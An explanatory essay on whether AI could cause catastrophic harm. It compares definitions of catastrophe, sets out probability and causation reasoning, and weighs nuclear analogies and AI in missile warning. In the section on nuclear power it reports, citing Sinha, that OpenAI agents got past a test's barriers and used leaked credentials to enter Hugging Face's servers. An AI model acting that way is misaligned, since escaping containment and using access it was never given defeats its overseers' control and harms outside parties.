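# Could AI-driven damage reach catastrophic scale? The arguments from nuclear weapons, infrastructure and past technologies

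## What counts as catastrophic damage, and how AI could add to it

Catastrophic damage from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that an AI system contributed to and that exceeds a stated threshold of deaths or financial losses. Much of the worry concerns dangers that already exist. Nuclear-armed states could build AI into the systems that warn them of attack, and a false warning could start a war. Power companies, banks and computer networks could come to depend on the same few AI systems, so that one fault stops many of them at once. Sceptics reply that AI will spread slowly enough for societies to find its hazards and guard against them, as past technologies did.

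The two camps often misunderstand each other because "catastrophic" has no settled meaning. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers blamed part of the confusion on writers who use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The smallest event described as existential is vastly larger than the smallest described as catastrophic.

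### The thresholds in use

California law sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and the act took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

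To fall under the act, an incident must be large enough, and the model must have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A supervised AI system that blacks out a region through an honest error would not qualify, however many people die. The act also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to include the American military's use of AI in nuclear warning. The act's size threshold is therefore more useful here than the rest of its definition.

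*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on hazards from asteroids to pandemics, sets a much higher threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They left the range in between vague because they saw no need for an exact cut-off. By their measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and both world wars.

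To make their questions checkable, forecasters often define a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance that more than 10% of humans would die within five years. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that would be more than 800 million deaths. Neither world war killed close to a tenth of the people alive at the time.

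Definitions also differ for extinction, which is a higher threshold still. The 2022 tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require that every living human has disappeared. They distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses: a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a state in which people survive but have lost all influence over their future. "Existential catastrophe" covers all three. The claim that a disaster would be existential is much stronger than the claim that it would reach any of the lower thresholds, because it implies that every later attempt at recovery would fail.

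| Threshold | Deaths | Losses | Deaths as a multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50, counting serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property | 1 |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million | $10 trillion | 200,000 |
| A tenth of humanity | about 820 million | none stated | about 16 million |
| Extinction | about 8.2 billion | none stated | about 164 million |

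Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a water utility's control computers and 60 people die. The incident would pass California's threshold, but 10 million deaths would be about 170,000 times that toll, and the loss of a tenth of humanity nearly 14 million times. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed roughly 230,000 people, thousands of times the Californian figure, yet it still falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. By *The Economist*'s estimates of its death toll, COVID-19 was a global catastrophe under the 10-million-death standard. In an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay used those estimates to calculate that losing a tenth of humanity, the forecasters' standard, would be at least 40 times worse than the pandemic.

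Some definitions of catastrophe don't use numbers. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) use the jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophes as events of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses. Posner placed the 2004 tsunami at the bottom of that class. CNAS sorts crises by how well governments can cope. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first beyond the state's power to manage, while an existential event would overwhelm every state. This approach is useful because it accounts for resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. The same blackout could be a nuisance in one country and a catastrophe in another. But nobody can say in advance exactly how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe.

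A $2 billion software failure shows that AI can do catastrophic damage by California's definition, but not whether it can kill 10 million people. A good argument that AI will not wipe out humanity doesn't settle that question either.

### Analogy, amplification and AI as a danger in its own right

People who call AI dangerous may be making any of three claims. The first, an argument from analogy, is that AI is probably capable of catastrophe because it resembles a technology known to be capable of it. The second, amplification, is that AI makes an existing danger more likely, larger or harder to recover from. The third is that AI is a danger in its own right, for example because a highly capable system might pursue its own goals and resist attempts to stop it. Analogy and amplification are the subject here.

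These claims need different evidence. Someone who argues that AI amplifies the danger of nuclear war can take the size of the harm as given, because such a war could kill millions of people. They need to show that AI would make it more likely or worse. Someone who argues by analogy needs to show that AI itself could cause harm on that scale, which is disputed. Either argument can succeed even if the other fails. For example, an AI system that garbles a missile warning could make nuclear war more likely without resembling a bomb in any way.

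CNAS argues that AI could amplify existing dangers, and that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of ones the American government already ranks as priorities, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse. It adds that AI could also weaken the response to a crisis by flooding the public with falsehoods when officials most need people to believe them. In June 2024, CNAS judged that AI had not yet significantly changed the catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not in an obvious way. It was assessing systems much weaker than today's, which militaries and industries had barely begun to adopt.

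Arguments from analogy are hard to avoid in this area because many large risks have no statistics or well-tested models. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that analysts of such risks must fall back on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. People usually argue that a new thing could cause a certain harm because it shares features with a known thing that has caused it. The analogy is strong if those features produce the harm, but weak if they merely accompany it, however many there are.

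A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads like an infectious disease in that each case produces new cases through contact. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that a worm can reach a great many machines quickly, and faster where the machines are closely connected. It doesn't show that a worm would kill people, because a disease kills by damaging the body and a worm does nothing equivalent. A claim about deaths needs a separate argument about what the infected machines were doing, such as running a hospital.

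A careful analogy also has to account for differences that could prevent the harm. For example, engineers can repair every copy of a program with one update, unlike doctors treating a population of patients. Even a strong analogy shows only that something could happen, not how often it would.

### From a first failure to a catastrophe

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular cause could lead to a particular harm. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a general one for AI. In it, a hazardous process involving AI has real-world consequences, which spread widely. Attempts to intervene fail, and the result is a civilization-scale catastrophe. Attempts to preserve or restore what is needed for recovery also fail, and the outcome is existential. Someone concerned with catastrophic damage rather than extinction can stop at the catastrophe, but has to explain every step up to it.

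An AI system that prepares software updates for banks could send out a faulty one that stops card payments at one bank. The fault would spread if other banks used the same product. Attempts to fix it would fail if the damaged machines would not restart and engineers could not reach them remotely. The outage would become a catastrophe, on the 10-million-death standard, only if payments stayed down for so long that the supply of food, fuel and medicine broke down across many countries. It would be existential only if humanity could then never rebuild.

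Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each of these transitions needs separate support. In the example, how often updates are faulty depends on the quality of the AI system and of the testing. How far the fault spreads depends on how many banks bought the same product. Whether intervention works depends on staff, spare equipment and the option of taking cash, and the death toll depends on factors such as food stocks. Researchers could prove that an AI system writes faulty updates without learning anything about food stocks.

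Each added step also lowers the probability, though often by less than an analyst would estimate by examining each safeguard separately under normal conditions. Suppose one faulty update in ten spreads widely, and engineers normally fail to contain one fault in ten. If the second figure still holds after a fault has spread, one faulty update in a hundred gets past both barriers. But a widespread outage may cut off the engineers' own phones and remote access. If they fail eight times in ten under those conditions, eight faulty updates in a hundred get through.

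Sienicki and Sienicki also note that some steps in the sequence can happen together and that a pathway can begin partway through. AI might therefore worsen a disaster it had no role in starting. For example, a storm could bring down power lines, and the utility could find that it can no longer plan repairs without an AI system that needs power. Blocking one step closes one pathway but may leave others open. Their framework is purely conceptual, and they put no probability on any of the steps.

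### How a small yearly risk adds up

For amplification, the quantity of interest is the change that AI makes to a risk people already run. Let *p* be the chance of some catastrophe in a single year. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

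1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 1.5%, the 30-year chance rises by about ten percentage points, to 1 − 0.985^30, or 36%. These yearly chances are illustrative. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a nuclear war, for instance, or the effect of AI on it.

A change of this size would take a long time to detect from experience. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the probability of going 30 years without one is 74%, and at 1.5% it is still 64%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not increased the risk.

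Assuming a constant *p* is crude. Bostrom and Cirkovic asked the contributors to their book to consider how each risk might develop over time, because the factors behind it change. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.5% for ten years, and better safeguards then brought it back to 1%, the 30-year figure would be about 30%, compared with 36% if the rise were permanent and 26% if there were no rise.

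The formula's result is only as reliable as the estimate of *p* put into it. Asteroid impacts leave a physical record, so if a type of impact has occurred about once every thousand years, with no trend, we can justify a yearly chance of about 0.1%. There is no comparable record for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and Bostrom and Cirkovic see no rigorous way to assign it a probability.

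*p* also depends on the threshold of harm, so a figure for *p* means little unless its author states that threshold. For example, if AI makes blackouts larger but not more frequent, the yearly chance of one that kills more than 50 people goes up, even though the yearly chance of any blackout stays the same.

### When damage counts as AI-driven

In a hypothetical case, an officer in a missile-warning centre has ten minutes to brief a commander. One satellite has detected heat at a foreign missile base, but two radars show nothing. An AI system condenses these reports into a single line that wrongly announces a launch. The officer passes it on, and the commander puts missile crews on alert. The other side sees this and raises its own alert, and a war follows. The AI's error contributed to the war even though humans made every decision.

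The standard way to decide whether the AI system caused the war is a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the system's contribution, keeping everything else the same. By this test, the mistaken summary caused the war if there would have been no war without it, but not if the commander had already decided to raise the alert.

To apply the test, we have to choose what would have replaced the AI system. The war counts as AI-driven if the alternative is the officer reading the raw reports, who might have noticed the silent radars, but not if it is a tired human analyst, who might have written the same wrong line. It is more realistic to compare the AI system with whatever the centre would actually have used.

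The test can also miss a cause. If a faulty printout had independently convinced the commander that a launch had occurred, removing either error alone would have changed nothing, so the test would count neither as a cause. The test is also easy to meet. The satellite meets it too, since there would have been no war without it. Meeting the test therefore makes the AI system one cause among several and does not settle who is to blame.

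For a whole class of events, we can ask what share AI caused. In the illustration above, AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%. If AI only adds catastrophes and never prevents one, about a third of those that occur would not have occurred without it. But AI might also prevent some by catching errors that people miss. Suppose it prevents 0.3 percentage points of yearly risk and adds 0.8. The total is again 1.5%, but AI now causes more than half of the catastrophes. The overall change in risk, rather than the share of catastrophes AI causes, determines whether people are safer with AI or without it.

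Existing definitions handle the officer's case differently. California's act does not define "materially contribute", but it does include a small counterfactual test, which excludes risks from information that a model provides if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than such a model. The act's exemption for lawful federal activity would probably exclude an American officer's case anyway. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, includes one question about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than a tenth of humanity and another about a catastrophe of that size "directly caused by AI". If the officer's war killed that many people, it would count under the first question, but respondents could reasonably disagree about the second, because two human decisions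 came between the summary and the alert.

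## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The best-known comparison between AI and nuclear war is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed on May 30, 2023. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for research on the effects of nuclear war. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI.

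The sentence ranks priorities without giving reasons. A government can sensibly give two dangers the same priority when they have nothing in common except the amount of harm they might do. The sentence also lists pandemics, which work nothing like nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes the nuclear comparison more explicit, with a headline putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He was comparing two groups of researchers who foresaw a danger, which doesn't show whether AI could do as much damage as a nuclear bomb.

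### The argument from shared features

An argument that it could do so can be pieced together from the likenesses that various authors point out:

1. Nuclear weapons can cause a catastrophe, even by the standard of 10 million deaths.
2. AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, meaning that people can turn the same knowledge to peaceful or destructive ends.
3. Rival powers develop both in a race.
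4. Both permit errors that nobody can reverse.
5. Both alarmed their own inventors.
6. So AI can probably cause a catastrophe too.

The premises are broadly true, but they support the conclusion only if dual use, racing, irreversibility or alarm helps explain why nuclear weapons can kill so many people.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found dual use among the most common reasons for making the comparison. Dual use makes a technology hard to ban, which affects how likely people are to misuse it, but it has no bearing on how much damage the technology can do. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertilizer and an explosive, and it has never threatened civilization. A hydrogen bomb would be just as deadly if nuclear reactions had no peaceful use.

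The race matters more. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads because each feared falling behind the other. Racing makes a dangerous technology more plentiful and leaves less time for caution, but it doesn't make a harmless one dangerous. The same two countries raced to the Moon, and few people died. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, though they see the makings of one in military AI. Politicians are less careful with such language. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

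Irreversibility comes closer to explaining the harm, since no commander can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, relies heavily on this feature in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). With AI, though, the irreversible step is often the release of the technology rather than the damage. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, but engineers can often restore a computer network after an attack that used it. Harm can also be irreversible without being catastrophic if its scale is small, as in a fatal car crash.

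The inventors' alarm is evidence of danger rather than a cause of it, so its weight depends on what the inventors know. In September 2026, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that no other human activity poses as much danger as AI. The physicists who worried about the bomb had a calculation behind them. Splitting one nucleus of uranium-235 releases about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules, and a kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei. Splitting them all would release

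(3.2 × 10^−11) × (2.6 × 10^24) ≈ 8 × 10^13 joules,

or as much as 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about three-quarters of that. AI researchers have no formula that turns a model's abilities into a number of deaths. They may be right all the same, but much depends on matters outside their field, such as how hospitals cope without computers.

The calculation also indicates that the list of likenesses leaves out the properties that make nuclear weapons catastrophic, none of which AI shares. Each weapon packs enough energy to destroy a city into an object that a missile can carry across the world in half an hour, and states keep thousands of them.

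### Where the two technologies differ

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that a nuclear weapon has one basic use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon. This weakens the case that AI as such could cause a catastrophe, because most of its uses, such as translating a letter, could not lead to mass death. It also makes the dangerous uses harder to separate from the safe ones. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to look for. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see no similar dividing line in AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

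Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, while anyone can copy software. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build AI models. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that controls on chips can be as effective as controls on uranium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China, and note that better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they have. Someone who copies a finished model also avoids the expense of developing it, so copying puts dangerous abilities within reach of groups that could never build a bomb.

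Horowitz and Kahn add that the spread of AI is less alarming in one respect, because its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms its owner's standing. A leaked model from several years ago should therefore worry governments less than a stolen bomb of the same age, at least where defenders have better AI.

Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than advances in AI. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris on paper filters. According to an essay published by West Point's Modern War Institute, the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would leave no such trace. Outsiders often have to rely on what a developer discloses. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*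 (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic could have chosen not to disclose this ability.

Secrecy about AI capabilities mostly adds to the danger. A government that overestimates a rival's AI may rush its own into service, and one that underestimates it may leave its defences unprepared. Secrecy also delays agreement about the danger, since governments have seen no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. The lack of such an event also means that the evidence that AI can cause destruction on that scale is much weaker than the evidence about the bomb was in August 1945.

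The most important difference for the scale of harm is that a warhead contains its own destructive power and an AI model does not. A model on an isolated computer can only give output to the person at the keyboard. The damage it can do depends on how that person uses the output or on what else people connect the model to, such as a power grid, a laboratory, a payment network, or a commander who trusts its reports. This is a strong reason not to treat a model as a kind of bomb. Societies can also protect themselves by refusing a connection or keeping a manual alternative. But thousands of separate organizations make these connections for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them has to keep track of the total, so a country could become dangerously dependent on AI without anyone having decided that it should.

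### Nuclear power as the comparison for accidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that accidents involving otherwise benign AI should be compared with nuclear power rather than, as is usual, with nuclear weapons. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets military AI aside. They reason that if a country adopts unsafe AI products, the accidents will happen mainly in that country, so its government has a reason to regulate them and little to gain from competing with other countries to lower safety standards. Nuclear power fits this pattern. States raced to build warheads but not power stations, and in many countries public opposition to the stations was so strong that the industry never reached its potential.

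The Chernobyl disaster supports part of this argument. When a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, the worst harm was nearby. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Scientists working with United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. That is far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but 10 million deaths would be 2,500 times as many. But fallout also reached other countries. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government had announced the accident, and some British sheep farmers faced restrictions until 2012.

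The causes of the accident fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Soviet specialists knew of dangerous flaws in the reactor's design, but the operators had incomplete information about them. The Soviet state stood to suffer most of the damage from an accident and still ran the reactors, so having something to lose does not guarantee caution, especially in a government that hides its failures.

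The backlash after Chernobyl spread abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its plants. Some people in the AI industry seem to expect a similar sequence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand. The hope that a disaster would lead to regulation also depends on the first big accident being small enough to learn from.

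Software shared across countries is a harder case. Fallout thins with distance, but a faulty update reaches every customer intact, however far away. The supplier's country may therefore have too little incentive to prevent the fault. Suppose a faulty update to an AI system would cost its users worldwide $10 billion, including $1 billion in the supplier's own country, and that $2 billion of testing would prevent the fault. Testing would save the world $8 billion overall, but if the supplier's country paid for it, that country would spend $2 billion to save itself $1 billion. Foreign customers could change that incentive by demanding the tests or suing for their losses, but only if they can inspect the product or do without it.

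An accident can also affect people who never adopted the AI system involved. Sinha describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got past the barriers around a test. They used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nuclear power is therefore a good comparison for something like a diagnostic tool built and used in one hospital, but a poor one for a product many countries depend on or an agent that can reach other people's computers.

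### Nuclear winter and slower kinds of harm

Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in *Today's AI Threat* (2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that harm from AI resembles nuclear winter more than a nuclear strike. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight high in the atmosphere, and harvests would fail even in countries far from the war. The famine could kill more people than the explosions, according to some models. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI as a disruption that moves through global systems in a similar way, and give disinformation, political polarization and the spread of synthetic media as examples. They worry that comparing AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

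Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the 2023 statement, draws a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A "decisive" catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, usually caused by an extremely powerful AI system. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, each serious in its own area, until together they cause a collapse.

The comparison with nuclear winter works well for indirectness but less well for speed. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) says a nuclear winter would destroy civilization in months or years, whereas the effects of climate change take decades or centuries. Months or years is slow only compared with a blast. Nuclear winter also has a clear trigger, so preventing the war prevents the winter, whereas polarization has no single starting point. The smoke would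 cause mass death by disrupting the food supply, and anyone who expects mass death from disinformation has to identify an equivalent step. A long failure of the power grid is a closer comparison, since most of the deaths would come after the power failed, as clean water, fuel and medicine ran short.

Scientists are still working out how bad a nuclear winter would be. A UN-mandated panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and a limited war might not cause an irreversible winter. "As bad as nuclear war" could therefore mean anything from the loss of one city to a worldwide famine.

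### Nuclear weapons as one comparison among several

Makrehchi, writing in October 2025, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its capacity for irreversible, global harm, and the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work and production. Makrehchi also sees AI as continuing, in other ways, fifty years of computing, from the personal computer to the smartphone. Makrehchi expects societies to manage AI's typical effects much as they managed those of earlier technologies, while preparing separately for rare extreme outcomes. According to Makrehchi, the main difference from nuclear technology is that AI spreads much faster, perhaps too fast for treaties.

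Makrehchi takes some comfort from the fact that every great technological upheaval in history eventually became governable. This is limited reassurance, because we would not be here to observe an upheaval that had ended civilization. A regulator also can't tell from the three comparisons alone which one fits a particular AI system. Makrehchi proposes tests for this, such as whether audits and incident reports reduce harm or whether harm grows faster than oversight. These tests are sensible, but regulators could use them without the nuclear comparison.

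By itself, the analogy shows only that a new technology can quickly become capable of unprecedented destruction. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This precedent is a reason not to dismiss AI catastrophe merely because nothing like it has happened before, but it gives no reason to think that AI is capable of such destruction.

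Much of the literature doesn't try to show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Hatz found that authors mostly use nuclear history to think about governance. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and use the boldness of such plans to make radical proposals for AI respectable. These uses can be valid even if the technologies differ greatly, but they generally assume that AI is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) openly assumes that the risks of military AI are comparable to those of nuclear weapons, and favours clarity over a precise analogy.

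A government has to know how dangerous and how accessible an AI system is before it can choose an analogy, and the analogy can't provide those facts. In an earlier report for RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Vermeer concluded that nuclear-style controls may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model.

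Most analysts therefore focus on specific mechanisms, which they can check step by step. According to Axios, experts generally worry that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. For AI in nuclear command, for example, researchers can find out which tasks militaries assign to machines and test whether officers catch the machines' mistakes.

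## How AI could change the chance of nuclear war

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state orders or withholds its nuclear weapons. Few analysts expect a government to hand the launch decision to a machine. The more common worry is the one in RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018), that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a weapon. The argument has five premises:

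1. A nuclear war would be catastrophic.
2. Its likelihood depends on reliable warning, time to decide, each side's confidence that it could retaliate, and the caution of the people in charge.
3. AI weakens at least one of these.
4. Nuclear-armed states will adopt AI anyway.
5. Safeguards will not offset the effect.
6. So AI raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Premise 3 is easy to satisfy. A technology that slightly shortened the time available to decide but greatly improved warning would satisfy it and still leave the world safer. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, and the safeguards in that premise have to include AI's own benefits.

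### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set their threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions within a few years, a tenth of the death toll that Bostrom and Cirkovic use. A large nuclear war would exceed both thresholds. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the countries it targeted. A war in which only one or two small weapons were used might not reach either threshold, since the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed at least 214,000 people in total.

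The highest estimates depend on nuclear winter. In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from wars of different sizes would affect crops and fisheries. The table gives three of their scenarios.

| War | Soot high in the atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
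| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these scenarios, hunger threatens nine to fifteen times as many people as the weapons kill directly. The hunger figures assume that countries stop trading food.

The main dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to stay up for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found that only about 0.2 million tonnes would do so, roughly a twenty-fifth of the figure in the table's first row. Climate scientists including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too early.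 A 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, traced the sequence from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and found large gaps in the data and models.

The first premise holds at the 10-million-death threshold regardless of soot's effects, because even the smallest war in the table would kill 27 million people directly. At the forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million deaths, the premise depends on those effects, because the largest war would directly kill less than half that number.

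### Two false alarms

The case for the second premise is largely historical. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a mass of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

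On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to advise his superiors before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

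People often cite Petrov's decision as an example of why humans should stay in charge. He drew on his idea of what a real attack would look like, which no sensor measured. But another officer might have passed the warning on, and Petrov later said he had been only about half sure.

The two alarms also support the case for better machines. In 1979 a human mistake caused the alarm, and independent sensors showed it was false. The 1983 alarm would not have happened if the satellite could have told a bright cloud from a rocket. Two episodes that ended well are not enough to estimate how often human judgement would succeed.

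### Six routes from AI to nuclear war

The third premise needs a mechanism. Maas and colleagues describe six.

| Where AI comes in | How it could contribute to war |
|---|---|
| Launch and targeting decisions | A system acts on a false alarm, or picks targets without human supervision |
| Pressure on leaders | Conflict speeds up, and leaders decide in haste |
| Neighbouring systems | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence computer disrupts nuclear command |
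| The information leaders receive | Forgeries and errors mislead them about a rival |
| Cyberattack | An attacker uses AI to break into nuclear command systems |
| The nuclear balance | Better tracking of a rival's weapons makes striking first more tempting |

Any of these could lead one side to escalate, or move to a higher level of force or threat. A state might escalate deliberately because it thinks it has gained an advantage. Maas and colleagues also distinguish three unintended forms of escalation: "inadvertent" escalation, which follows from incorrect information; "catalytic" escalation, which a third party provokes; and "accidental" escalation, in which people and machines fail together and nobody makes a properly informed decision to launch.

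Inadvertent and deliberate nuclear wars require different remedies. Better information could prevent an inadvertent war, but it might encourage a deliberate one if a government learned exactly where its rival's missiles were.

### Misread warnings and misplaced trust

An AI missile-warning system would learn from past sensor readings which patterns indicate a launch and which are harmless. In a crisis it would receive unfamiliar readings, because both sides would be moving launchers, jamming radars and flying unusual patrols. The system might then misclassify these readings with high confidence. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides, so developers have no records of one to fill the gap.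 They can simulate such wars, but the simulations contain guesses about how an enemy would behave.

Even a very accurate system would have trouble with an event as rare as a nuclear attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99.9% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

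(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. Nearly every alarm is false, because days without an attack are so much more common. If AI cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01% a day, the chance that an alarm is real rises only to about 1%.

The old system produces about ten false alarms in 27 years, and the new one about one. This improvement is still valuable if officers treat alarms as before, but those who have seen only one alarm in a career may take it more seriously. If officers accepted 2% of the old system's false alarms as real, they would accept 0.2 on average over the 27 years. If they accepted 20% of the new system's false alarms, the average would still be 0.2, so the new system would be no better than the old one, and above 20% it would be worse.

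A second, independent sensor would help far more. If it has the same error rates as the original system, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million days. If both alarms sound, the chance of a real attack is about 50%. This gain disappears if one AI system interprets the data from both sensors, because a single flaw could then produce both alarms.

In a severe crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand, and a single alarm from the original system would then have a 50% chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime, although the system might also be less reliable because of unfamiliar data.

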